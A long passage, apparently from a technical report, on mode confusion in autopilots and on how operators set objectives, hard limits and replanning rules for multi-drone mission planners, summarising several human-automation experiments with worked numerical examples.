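Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already analysed the case by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft was holding the new altitude. Rushby added this repair to his model and ran the search again. It found that a pilot who pressed "altitude hold" on the way up would now cancel the capture without expecting to. He changed that button so that it only suspended capture, but the next run showed that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling off would believe capture was off, although the aircraft would still level off. When he made the system ignore the capture button at that point, the program searched all seven reachable states and found no mismatch.

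Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other goals, but they had not reported the problem with altitude hold in their review by hand. Rushby does not know whether his model matches the real autopilot, so the later surprises may exist only in the model. These surprises still show why a designer should repeat the whole search after each repair.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that reverses the pilot's belief at random. He then added a light that is on whenever capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With the light, the pilot's belief was correct after every action. The light might not have helped the captain in the simulator, who turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the display changed, too soon to have read it. Rushby treats a wrong belief as unimportant if the pilot corrects it before the next action.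 This is too lenient for the drone planner, because the drone can fly away from a person on a rooftop while the operator does nothing.

### Whether the display carries enough information

The results of a search with two machines depend on what the analyst assumes the operator believes. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann avoid this with a test that assumes the operator knows all the rules. If two states look the same on the display but the same event leads to different results in each, even that operator cannot predict what will happen. Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* proposes a formal procedure for generating the display and the manual, focusing on what information they contain rather than how the screen looks.

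Andre and Degani applied this reasoning to the cruise control that sped up on Degani's exit ramp. They required that a driver be able to tell what state it was in without remembering earlier actions. The cruise control failed this requirement because its controls looked the same whether the driver had set no speed or was overriding a set speed with the pedal. Rushby reports that Degani and Heymann found a comparable fault in an autopilot then in use.

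In *Autopilot Tutor*, Sherry, Feary and colleagues report a similar ambiguity in an autopilot whose software they had modelled. It displays the same label whether the aircraft will level off at the assigned altitude or fly away from it, so the pilot has to use other readings to work out which will happen. Their remedy is a training program that shows what each control will do at that moment, though they had not yet tested it on pilots.

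The drone display would fail the same test if it labeled both "search" and "track" as "on task". When their batteries ran low, one drone would fly home and another would stay on its search lines, and the operator could not tell in advance which would leave.

In *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) analyzed a representative specification that was not taken from an aircraft in service. They proved that, on one pilot's side of the cockpit, different combinations of modes always produced different displays. They still found a hidden mode, a state that changes how the system responds but is not on the display. One switch sometimes turned off the mode labels, depending on a setting that the pilot could see only on the copilot's display. They thought this was probably a minor source of confusion.

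### Design features that invite mode errors

Leveson and colleagues drew on Sarter and Woods's studies to list design features that often lead to mode confusion. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, name six of these features, shown here with invented examples from the flood search. By 2002 the list had grown to about 15 items.

| Feature | Meaning | Example |
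|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The same entry or label means different things in different modes | "40" sets the drone's height in "search" but the width of its circle in "track" |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar tasks need different actions | Recalling a searching drone takes one press, but recalling a tracking drone takes two |
| Indirect mode change | The automation changes mode without a command | A low battery sends a tracking drone home |
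| Lack of feedback | The display does not show the current mode or a coming change | No warning appears before the battery limit |
| Limit on the operator's authority | The system restricts what the operator can command | The planner will not let a returning drone resume its search |
| Unintended side effect | A command does something extra | Moving a search boundary also clears the list of people found |

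Each item on the list deserves a closer look, but the right response may be to leave the feature alone. Joshi and colleagues point out that automation needs some indirect mode changes to be useful, and that some side effects are convenient. They also count ignored commands as a possible source of confusion. Rushby's last repair introduced an ignored command, because pressing his capture button did nothing while the aircraft was levelling off.

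Rodriguez and colleagues looked for these features in the descent logic of a flight management system. They based the logic on a pilot's guide for the MD-11 airliner but invented much of the detail. If the aircraft was still too fast 750 feet above the altitude where a speed limit began, the system stopped the descent and entered an overspeed mode. A message about the speed appeared on the keypad unit, but the main mode display stayed the same, so the pilot had no way to know that the mode had changed. They suggested announcing when the descent stopped and when it started again. They also compared the guide with the specification and found that the two gave different conditions for starting an early descent.

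Joshi and colleagues turned several of the features into automatic searches. To find every way into an unusual mode, they claimed that no event could lead to it, let the software find a counterexample, added that exception to the claim and repeated the process. For one default mode, they started with 19 known ways in and found two more. Both were unsurprising in hindsight, but people who knew the specification well had missed them.

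Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, looked for ambiguities in a system's specification as well as in its interface. They found 23 transitions for which the specification allowed more than one result. Two manufacturers could therefore follow it correctly and build systems that behave differently, and a driver used to one would be misled by the other. Another 52 transitions broke at least one of the paper's rules for showing the driver the system's state.

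### Beliefs, plans and unread displays

Analysts can't directly observe what an operator believes, so Rushby suggests using training material or expectations that specialists find plausible. He argues that this is good enough for finding error-prone designs, because the aim is to expose faults, not to prove that there are none. A mismatch with a plausible belief deserves attention even if some operators know better, but a search that finds no mismatch shows only that the design fits the belief the analyst tested.

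Operators' beliefs about how a system works vary considerably, so analysts should test several. Mauro and colleagues asked 89 pilots why an aircraft kept climbing after its pilot had dialled in a new altitude during a capture. Forty-four gave only acceptable explanations, 37 gave no acceptable ones, and eight gave a mixture. Rushby mentions a proposal that people unconsciously drop the rarely used parts of what they learn, so the manual's rules without those parts would be a sensible second belief to test.

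The number of states is a harder problem for planners than for the systems Rushby modeled. His models had between seven and 14 states, and he considers tens of millions routine for this kind of program. But a single drone can visit ten areas in 3,628,800 orders. Pairing every actual order with every order the operator might believe gives about 13 trillion combinations, before counting modes or other drones. Some methods can handle far more states than a program that lists them one by one, but an analyst will usually have to simplify the model. One way is to replace the plan with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has changed since the operator last saw it. A search could then show whether the planner can revise a plan without telling the operator, but not whether the operator would understand the new plan.

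The studies of missed mode changes showed that pilots may not read even a correct display. Joshi and colleagues proved that the labels differ, but not that a pilot will notice the difference. Rushby acknowledges that his method cannot detect problems caused by excessive demands on the operator's attention. Neither he nor Joshi and colleagues measured whether pilots made fewer mistakes with a repaired design.

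Later work has widened the analysis. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines exhaustive search with simulations that follow events through time. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a hazard analysis method that can also include the operator's organization and its safety culture.

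## Setting the planner's objectives, weights and hard limits

An operator who knows which mode a planner is in can still get a bad plan if the planner is working towards the wrong balance of objectives. Somebody has to set that balance before the mission and may have to change it while the drones are in the air. The methods for doing so differ in what the operator has to supply and in how they fail.

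### Four ways to state priorities

The weighted sum, which picked plan A in the flood search, needs one weight per objective. Equal weights often don't give the objectives equal influence. If the available plans range from 0.50 to 0.90 on coverage and only from 0.60 to 0.65 on battery reserve, coverage almost entirely determines which plan is chosen when the weights are equal. An operator who raises the weight on reserve will see no change in the chosen plan until the weight is much higher. Showing the operator each objective's range across the available plans would explain why.

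With a strict ranking, the operator only puts the objectives in order. The planner picks the plans that score best on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. If coverage comes first, a plan with 0.81 coverage and 0.05 tracking beats plan A, which has 0.80 and 0.50. Few operators would accept that loss of tracking for the people on the rooftops in exchange for 0.01 more coverage. Exact ties are rare, so reordering the lower objectives usually has no effect. A designer can soften the ranking by treating all plans within, say, 0.05 of the best score as tied.

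Software can also convert a ranking into weights, but this is a different method and has the faults of a weighted sum. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) describes an experiment by Bruni and Cummings in which people matched missiles to targets this way. They did no better than with a more manual method, but they needed significantly fewer steps.

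In a third method, the operator picks one objective to maximise and sets a minimum level, or floor, for each of the others. Suppose the planner must maximise coverage while keeping tracking at 0.55 or more. Plan A fails because its tracking is 0.50, and plan C wins with a coverage of 0.60. If the operator lowers the floor to 0.50, plan A wins with a coverage of 0.80. Setting the floor 0.05 higher therefore reduces coverage by 0.20. The operator may have guessed the floor, and won't know about this loss unless the display shows how much each floor reduces coverage. If the floors are too high, no plan meets them all. For example, none of the three plans reaches both 0.70 on tracking and 0.60 on reserve. The planner also ignores any improvement above a floor, so when two plans tie on coverage it may return one that the other dominates.

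Floors have a practical advantage over weights because people can state them in real units. A commander can give and defend an instruction such as "Keep at least eight of the ten people in sight", but a weight of 0.3 on tracking is much harder to argue about.

Finally, the planner can compute a set of non-dominated plans and let the operator choose. The operator supplies no numbers and sees the actual trade-offs. However, this takes time, and the set usually grows as objectives are added. It also leaves the planner without a rule for later decisions, because the operator has not explained the choice. When conditions such as the wind change, the planner has to query the operator again or estimate their preference. A reviewer might suspect a problem if an operator under pressure keeps choosing the first plan on the list.

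### A compromise that no weights can select

The weighted sum has a fault that careful tuning cannot fix. Suppose there are only two objectives, coverage and tracking, and three plans. Plan P scores (1, 0), plan Q scores (0, 1) and plan R scores (0.45, 0.45). R is non-dominated, since P beats it only on coverage and Q beats it only on tracking. If coverage has the weight *w* and tracking has the weight 1 − *w*, the totals are:

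- P: *w*
- Q: 1 − *w*
- R: 0.45*w* + 0.45(1 − *w*) = 0.45

Because *w* and 1 − *w* add to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so either P or Q beats R at every setting. An operator who wants a mix of tracking and searching will adjust the weight and see the drones switch from all tracking to all searching as *w* passes 0.5. This jump is the visible sign of the fault, and a finer slider would not prevent it.

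Strict ranking cannot select R either, but a floor can. If the planner maximises coverage while keeping tracking at 0.40 or more, only Q and R qualify, and R has the better coverage. R would also appear in a set of non-dominated plans. Scoring each plan by its weakest objective would also select R, which scores 0.45 while the others score zero.

People's preferences may often have this shape. Howe and colleagues, who built a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network, argued that a person's full objective is hard to write down in advance. According to Clare, one of their reasons was that people's evaluations are probably non-linear, meaning the value of a little more coverage depends on how much there already is.

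### Why a prohibition needs a hard limit

Suppose the rescue command bans drones from a helicopter's landing approach. A designer could express the ban as a weight by deducting 0.05 from the total of any plan that crosses the approach. A plan that crosses it and scores 0.75 before the deduction would still beat plan A, by 0.70 to 0.67. The planner would therefore break the ban whenever doing so raised a plan's score by more than 0.05.

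A large enough deduction keeps the planner from choosing a forbidden plan when an allowed one is available. In the flood search, totals run from 0 to 1, so no gain could make up for a deduction of 2. But if every available plan crosses the approach, the planner returns the least bad of them, and the operator may not notice that anything is wrong. With a hard limit, the planner would find no plan and have to report that, and a person would then decide what to give up.

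When a planner cannot satisfy every constraint, it can sometimes do something more useful than report failure. Howe and colleagues' scheduler still recommended schedules in this situation, and the user chose which violations to accept. That is reasonable for competing requests for satellite time, but for a helicopter approach, the drones need a safe fallback, such as flying home by a route outside the approach, while the operator resolves the conflict.

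### An experiment with three ways of setting priorities

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) tested whether operators do better when they can change a planner's priorities during a mission. The thirty participants were mostly students, with an average age of 21. Each supervised four simulated vehicles: two unarmed aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles searched for ten hidden targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones. The planner proposed schedules, which the operator could accept, modify or reject. The operator also identified targets and had to approve every missile launch.

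Ten people used each of the three interfaces. The first had a fixed objective, which favoured assigning as many tasks as possible, especially important ones, without long delays between them. The second let the operator select one priority at a time from five: covering new area, doing searches the operator had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The third allowed any combination of the five.

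A selected priority had a weight of 1.0 and an unselected one had 0.05. Destroying hostile targets instead had a weight of zero when unselected, so that the planner would not plan attacks without permission. The researchers offered no settings in between because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

Each operator flew two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders throughout were to track all targets and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, new orders arrived every five minutes. The operator first had to cover as much area as possible, then search two southern quadrants, then track targets closely while saving fuel, and finally destroy all hostile targets. The orders in this second mission forbade attacks for the first ten minutes.

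In the table, the first number of each pair comes from the mission with constant orders and the second from the mission with changing orders.

| Average result | Fixed objective | One priority at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 61% / 60% | 62% / 61% | 64% / 63% |
| Targets found | 72% / 90% | 87% / 91% | 84% / 89% |
| Time that vehicles tracked targets | 90% / 88% | 85% / 85% | 91% / 89% |
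| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 80% / 70% | 75% / 85% | 95% / 95% |
| Unknown targets relabelled correctly | 40% / 47% | 63% / 77% | 65% / 90% |
| Changes of priority per mission | none possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| People who attacked while orders forbade it | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the interfaces, but with ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Even the 15-point gap in targets found during the first mission was not significant. The single-priority interface had an advantage when only one thing mattered. In the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, its users found an average of 7.0 targets, compared with 5.9 with combinations and 5.8 with the fixed objective.

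The combination group had better situation awareness, which Clare and colleagues measured by sending the operators questions and by checking whether they relabelled unknown targets after receiving intelligence about them. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The mission with changing orders contained only two questions per person, so the combination group's 95 per cent means one wrong answer in 20, compared with six for the fixed-objective group. On these questions, the combination group's lead over the single-priority group fell just short of statistical significance. Clare also counted about 36 statistical tests in the analysis, and none of the differences in situation awareness remains significant after correcting for that many.

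The interfaces still differed in two ways. People who could combine priorities rated their own performance and confidence higher than the fixed-objective group did. People limited to one priority changed it about every 42 seconds, compared with every 97 seconds for the combination group. Clare and colleagues think the single-priority group had to keep trying one priority after another to get an acceptable plan. Four of the ten complained in writing about the restriction.

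All three people who broke the rules of engagement used the single-priority interface. With 30 participants, chance alone would put all three in the same group about 9 per cent of the time, so the pattern is suggestive but weak. Clare could not tell whether inexperience, poor training, the design or the number of changes caused the violations. An attack required both the "destroy" priority and the operator's approval of the launch, so the approval step did not stop these three people.

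The fixed-objective group obeyed the ban on attacks, but its operators could not enter the ban into the planner, so the planner kept proposing attacks. All ten operators had to press "cancel" in the approval window at least once, and nine did so at least twice. The button also relabelled the hostile target as unknown, and many operators did not change the label back when the orders later allowed attacks. The researchers had to exclude this group's attack results from the comparison for that mission. A hard limit against attack tasks for the first ten minutes would have prevented both the violations and the cancellations.

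Most real operators would have more training than these participants, who learned the system in about 45 minutes. Only one participant had served in the military, although an earlier experiment with the same system found no difference between people with and without military experience. All three groups found more targets when the orders changed. The regular reminders of what mattered may have helped, but the targets may also have been easier to find in that mission.

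### When operators pursue objectives of their own

Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned drone missions in advance, with up to 15 minutes for each plan. Some interfaces had sliders for the weights of five factors: target value, risk, missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged participants to maximise target value and minimise time. The best plans by those two measures came from an interface that did not let participants change the weights.

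Participants nevertheless gave their highest ratings to the interface that offered them the most control, and they trusted its plans more. In discussions afterwards, they confirmed that they had set their own tolerance for risk and had considered more than value and time.

Whether the operators made the plans worse depends on what the mission's commander cared about. If the instructions covered everything, the operators gave up target value or time for something nobody had asked for. If the commander also cared about losing aircraft but had left that out, the operators corrected an incomplete objective and scored lower for it. The scores don't show which is true because they measure only value and time. The way to find out is to show the commander a faster plan and a safer one, and ask which the operator should have flown. It would be better to do this before the mission and add risk to the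 stated objectives, or set a limit on it, so that each operator does not have to decide how much risk to accept.

Trust is a poor guide to whether the settings are right. In Forest and colleagues' study, trust rose while scores on the stated goals fell, and in the 2012 experiment confidence rose without a clear gain in performance. In *Dancing With Algorithms*, Gutzwiller and Reeder (2021) report that people preferred and trusted search behaviour more when they had helped a machine-learning system shape it. However, better plans can come with greater trust. Thomer (2007) designed a planner for routing military aircraft so that users could judge how far to trust it, and found that the design affected trust and, in some cases, the quality of the final plans. An organisation that lets operators adjust weights should therefore check the resulting plans against its stated goals as well as asking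 operators whether they like the controls.

### Who may change the weights, and what to log

In the 2012 experiment, a simulated command centre issued orders and the operator had to turn them into settings. None of these studies compared rules about who could change the weights, so the arrangement below is a judgement based on what went wrong in them.

The organisation that issues the orders should choose the objectives and set the hard limits. Conditions in the valley may change faster than headquarters can respond, so the operator should be able to change the weights, but only within an approved range, such as 0.2 to 0.5 for tracking. The planner should not choose new weights itself, but it may switch to a set that somebody approved in advance, such as the weights for "person found" mode. The system should log that switch as a change of weights.

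Tightening a hard limit and loosening it call for different rules. An operator who sees a helicopter enter the valley must be able to close that airspace at once, but reopening it should need the agreement of whoever is responsible for the ban. If the operator tightens a limit by raising the minimum battery charge when the drones are already far out, the current plan may break the new limit, and there may be no other plan that meets it. The system should immediately show which drones cannot comply.

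Each log entry needs the time, the person or mode responsible, the old and new settings, the plans before and after the change, and the scores of both plans under both sets of weights. If the drones switch from plan A to plan B, a reviewer could use those scores to see whether the new weights were enough to cause the switch without any change in the wind.

Operators are unlikely to type a reason for each of 28 changes in 20 minutes. Many of the changes in the single-priority group were probably trials to see what plan would result. The log should separate trials from the settings in force when the operator accepts a plan, and the operator should have to give a reason only when accepting, chosen from a short list such as "new orders" or "proposed plan unacceptable". The log should still keep the trials, because an operator who repeatedly switches between two priorities may want a compromise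 that the planner can't produce.

### Stating priorities in words

Operators may not think in terms of weights. Hanson and colleagues, as summarised by Clare and colleagues, found that people scheduling drones with an algorithm thought more about overall goals and tactics than about numerical optimisation. More recent work has tried to use such goals directly.

In *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, Singh, Miller and Reid (2021) showed 24 people plans for drones that had to photograph ships and visit certain sites. Over half of the participants had a qualification in computer science. In each of six tasks, the participants received information that the planner's model could not represent, such as fog over two squares of the map. They worked out a better plan by hand, then wrote instructions for the planner in ordinary language. The researchers translated these instructions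 into temporal logic, a notation for conditions such as "never" and "at some point", and ran the planner again.

The new plans scored about 10 per cent higher than the originals on a scale that added points for completed goals and deducted them for each action. Nine of the 144 attempts did not improve the plan, and one of those made it worse because the participant had misunderstood the news. On average, the new plans still scored about 8 per cent below the best possible. Participants had not seen the scoring rules or all the probabilities, so they could not have calculated the best plan.

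Most instructions described a result and left the method to the planner. This worked well in the fog task. In many participants' own plans, the drone took a photograph from a square three squares away from its next stop. Their written instructions only ruled out photographs in certain squares, and the planner found a position one square away from the stop. In a task involving a hostile ship with missiles, leaving the method to the planner led to plans that scored lower than the ones people had made by hand. Singh and colleagues believe participants would have corrected their instructions if they had seen the resulting plans, which the experiment did not allow.

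The method is still too slow for an operator in a hurry. The researchers took about 30 minutes to translate one person's instructions for all six tasks, and planning time rose from under a second to an average of 55 seconds. Language models might speed up the translation, the step examined in the 2026 comparison of models that write goals in planning notation. The researchers also encoded every instruction as a preference, which the planner tries to satisfy but may break. A preference is acceptable for avoiding a blurred photograph, but a no-fly zone, Singh and colleagues' opening example, would need a hard limit. The operator would also have to know whether the system had encoded an instruction as a preference or a hard limit.

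## Deciding when the planner may change its plan and when it must ask

Even if the agreed weights stay the same, a headwind can make plan B score higher than plan A. The organisation still has to decide beforehand whether the drones may then turn round without anyone's approval. It has to choose what prompts the planner to look for a new plan, how much better that plan must be, and which parts of the old plan must stay. It also has to choose whether the operator approves each change, can veto it, or only receives a notice.

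### What starts a revision

A planner can look for a new plan at fixed intervals. The operator knows when a change may come, but if the interval is two minutes, a drone can follow an outdated route for nearly that long. A planner that revises after particular events, such as a detection or the loss of a drone, can respond faster. However, the designer has to list those events in advance, and a storm that affects every drone can set off a burst of revisions. The planner can also search continuously and propose a change only when the gain is large enough. This spares the operator trivial proposals, but it fails when the gain depends on something missing from the planner's model, such as wind nobody has entered.

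Designers can combine these triggers. Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, describe a simulator whose planner could typically produce a new plan every ten seconds. In normal use, it alerted the operator only when the new plan's predicted performance was 10 per cent better than the current plan's. They point out that without such a margin, a planner treats even a 1 per cent gain as an improvement, while people are often satisfied with a plan that is good enough.

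The planner should not have to show a margin of improvement before replacing a plan that would break a hard limit. If the current plan would leave a drone without enough charge to get home, the planner must replace that plan, even with one that scores lower.

### How much better the new plan must be

After the weights change to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, plan B scores 0.67, which is 4.7 per cent higher than plan A's 0.64. If the planner may switch only for a gain of at least 5 per cent, the drones stay on plan A.

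The percentage is less meaningful than it looks because it depends on the plans' absolute scores. If every plan scored 0.20 higher, the same gain of 0.03 would be only 3.6 per cent, although the choice between the plans would be the same. A threshold also doesn't account for the time left. A gain of 4 per cent probably justifies a disruption with three hours of the search left, but may not with five minutes left.

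Even a rough threshold keeps the planner from switching repeatedly between plans. Under the original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, plan A beats plan B whenever A's reserve score is above 0.45. In a gusty wind that moves this score between 0.40 and 0.50, a planner with no threshold could turn the drones round every few minutes, so that they finished neither plan. Production managers call this problem nervousness. Small changes in demand or supply keep altering a factory's schedule, and people who have prepared for one version have to start again. With a threshold of 5 per cent, those gusts would not change the drones' plan.

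### Counting what a revision disturbs

A threshold on the gain doesn't account for how much of the plan changes. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina addressed this in 2006 by measuring plan stability. A planner can factor in stability by subtracting a small penalty from a new plan's total for each changed assignment.

In the flood search, switching from plan A to plan B changes ten assignments. The planner could instead repair plan A by sending only the drones nearest the rooftops to circle there, which changes two. Suppose the repaired plan scores 0.70 on coverage, 0.65 on tracking and 0.60 on reserve. With a penalty of 0.005 per change, the repair wins:

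| Plan | Total | Assignments changed | Penalty | Total after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unchanged | 0.64 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A, repaired | 0.66 | 2 | 0.01 | **0.65** |
| B | 0.67 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

The repair would also have failed the 5 per cent threshold, since it gains only 3.1 per cent. The choice of rule therefore determines whether anyone on the rooftops gets more attention.

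The size of the penalty matters just as much. Plan B scores best below 0.00125 per change, the repair scores best between 0.00125 and 0.01, and the original plan scores best above 0.01. Like a weight, the penalty sets an exchange rate. At 0.005, avoiding one changed assignment is worth 0.0125 of tracking. The people who approve the weights should therefore approve the penalty too, and the log should record it. They may also want a higher penalty for changing some assignments, such as a leg that a rescue boat is following.

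### Freezing part of the plan

A designer can also forbid some changes outright. *The only constant is change*, a blog post by the scheduling software company Timefold, gives the example of technicians who are already out on jobs. Their employer might freeze their assignments for the next hour and let the software reschedule the rest. The post warns that deciding what to freeze can be difficult, and suggests penalising disruption as an alternative.

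Freezing the next two minutes of each drone's route would let the operator rely on the map for at least that long. Hard limits would have to override the freeze, because a drone cannot keep to its route if a helicopter is about to cross it.

Operators can freeze some parts of a plan themselves. In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues built a disaster-response planner that lets a person assign a particular drone to a particular task. The program removes that drone's other options and then reallocates the remaining drones around the choice, so the operator can correct one assignment without rebuilding the whole plan.

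Another approach is to restrict changes tightly at first and relax the restriction only if necessary. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, describes an earlier method called SS-Replan that works this way. SS-Replan first keeps the order of the remaining actions and the choice of objects, and recalculates only positions and movements that depend on new observations. If it finds no suitable plan before a time limit, it drops the restriction. Such a system should tell the operator when it drops the restriction, since far more of the plan may then change.

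### When stability keeps a poor plan in force

A rule that discourages changes can also block a good one. Suppose that, under the original weights, a strong headwind cuts plan A's reserve score to 0.25 and its total to 0.60. Plan B's total of 0.64 is 6.7 per cent higher, so the drones switch. The wind then drops and plan A's total returns to 0.67. That is only 4.7 per cent above plan B's, so the 5 per cent threshold keeps the drones on B, even though conditions are the same as when A was the best plan.

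Repairs can cause the same problem more slowly. Each repair may change only two assignments, but after 15 repairs the drones could be flying a plan that the operator has never seen as a whole and that a planner starting from scratch would not choose. The system should therefore count changes from the last plan the operator approved, as well as from the last plan in force.

Tewari describes the travel-planning benchmark in which neither repair nor planning afresh was always better. Repair methods kept 86 to 92 per cent of an itinerary's content, compared with 57 to 65 per cent for planning afresh. One kind of repair had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in almost every setting. The exception was when disruptions were compounded and the strongest model did the replanning, where planning afresh succeeded more often. This makes sense, because a repair keeps decisions that the planner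 made for conditions that no longer exist.

A planner can repair its current plan by default and still calculate a fresh one at intervals, without flying it, to show how much better the fresh plan would be. In the worked example, plan B is only 0.01 better than the repair before penalties, a difference an operator could reasonably ignore. If the difference grew to 0.10, the operator would have a good reason to accept the disruption of switching plans.

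### How often to ask

Asking the operator to approve a worthwhile revision takes some of the operator's time. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured this demand in the four-vehicle simulator they later used to compare the three ways of setting priorities. Thirty-one people each flew three ten-minute missions. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission, a green button and a sound signaled that a better schedule was available.

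Pressing the button opened a comparison of the current and proposed schedules. The operator approved only the list of tasks. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves, swapped them when useful, chose their routes and went back to refuel, all without approval.

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports that rapid replanning could cause high workload and so worsen the whole system's performance. In surveys after the missions, about 35 per cent of participants were frustrated by the planner. Clare quotes one who complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". Others reported that they did not always understand what it was doing, and prompting operators less often would not have solved either problem.

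Only nine of the 31 participants followed the instructions and consistently reviewed plans when prompted that one was ready. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time, and they performed significantly worse. The nine still changed about 30 per cent of the proposed plans. People who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly whenever they chose increased their workload and made the vehicles less effective.

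The participants sorted themselves into the groups, so this does not prove that following prompts improves performance. The nine played more video games than average and had no military experience, and a negative attitude to drones was associated with poor performance. Training other people to answer every prompt might not give them the same results.

Cummings and colleagues then compared the nine operators, over 27 missions, with an operator who accepted every plan unchanged. With prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, the nine operators covered up to 30 per cent more area, but at 120 seconds the difference was not significant. The nine also found 20 to 50 per cent more targets at every prompt rate. They did no better at tracking targets or destroying hostile ones, which the planner already did well.

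The comparison supports using human judgement in searching, but it probably overstates what an average operator would add, because it left out the 22 weaker performers. It also measures more than the value of reviewing plans, because the nine operators could create new search tasks whenever they thought the vehicles were neglecting an area, and the obedient operator never did.

The interval between prompts also affected what the vehicles did. They searched when they had spare time, and a new tracking or attack task had to wait until the operator next approved a schedule. Longer intervals therefore left more time for searching, which probably explains why the obedient operator's vehicles covered more area as the interval grew. An organisation that lengthens the interval to reduce workload may shift effort from one objective to another without changing the weights.

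### When operators set the rate

The researchers next let operators choose the interval between prompts. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 people a dial that ran from 1 to 360 seconds and a way to turn the prompts off. Each person flew three 15-minute missions, with the dial initially set to 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the other.

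| Starting interval | 30 s | 45 s | 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who never changed it, out of 29 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Average interval over the mission | 65 s | 70 s | 102 s |
| Average interval at the end | 71 s | 81 s | 94 s |

Operators used the dial in 62 per cent of missions. They tended to lengthen the short intervals and shorten the long one, but their choices stayed close to the starting value. Two minutes seems to have been too long for many of them, possibly because they were bored.

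The starting interval also affected the results. Missions that began at 30 seconds had the fewest targets found and the least tracking time, and missions that began at 45 seconds had the most hostile targets destroyed. Yet the average time between operators' actual looks at new plans did not depend on the starting interval, so looking too often cannot easily explain the poor results at 30 seconds. The prompts may have distracted operators even when they did not respond.

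Workload was about the same at all three starting points, whereas in the earlier experiment it had risen when prompts came faster. Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let people moderate their own workload. This is plausible, but no group in the second experiment worked without the dial, and having it did not improve performance overall. In an earlier account of the study, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings report that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but worse tracking, so no single rate was best for every objective.

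An adjustable rate is still worth having, as long as someone tests the default. Many operators will leave it alone, and most of the others will change it only slightly. The 45-second setting did well in this simulator, but a planner with slower vehicles or fewer tasks would need its own test.

### Approval, veto or notice

Under management by consent, the planner acts only after the operator approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects in time. The difference matters most when the operator is not paying attention, because a missed message delays the action under consent but lets it go ahead unchecked under exception.

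*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) tested a veto in a simulation where each operator supervised four armed aircraft. Twelve people took part, three with each of four kinds of support. One group had a table of times and tasks, and another had the same information as a coloured timeline. A third group's timeline also predicted busy periods and recommended ways to spread out the work. For the last group, the computer armed and fired weapons automatically once the rules allowed it, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to stop each action. Operators in all four groups still did their own replanning.

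The group with the veto did best on several measures, including the time aircraft spent waiting for attention, but it destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often. The overall score already deducted points for such mistakes. A group can therefore score well overall despite an outcome no commander would accept, just as a plan can score well on a weighted sum despite breaking a prohibition.

These results are a warning, but three people per group is too few to give a reliable error rate. The differences in overall score between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. Mitchell and colleagues also cite the Patriot missile system, which often runs in a similarly automatic mode. During the war in Iraq, it shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

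Requiring consent can cause delays. In the same study, 63 per cent of waiting time in the mission with seven replanning events, and 72 per cent in the one with 13, occurred because the operator had not realised that an aircraft needed attention. A planner that must ask may wait much longer for the operator to notice the request than for the operator to decide.

The group that received both predictions and recommendations performed worst. Mitchell and colleagues think the display overwhelmed people by leading them to try to perfect the schedules of all four aircraft when they needed to fix only the next few minutes.

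Approval can also become too easy. *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022) reports a simulator study of ten military helicopter pilots, each working with three drones. Ground units asked to borrow the drones, and the pilot had to fit each request into the mission. Sometimes the pilots did this by hand, and at other times a planner offered several solutions or proposed the one it rated best. The researchers also stopped each mission without warning and asked the pilots to mark the drones' positions on an empty map.

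| Average result | By hand | Several solutions | One proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to handle a request | 25.2 s | 17.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 6 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Error in the drones' positions | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |

With a single proposal, the pilots responded fastest and reported the least work, but they knew less about where their drones were. Roth and Schulte suggest that people remember a solution better when they had to work through the decision. They describe the differences as trends, because none reached statistical significance.

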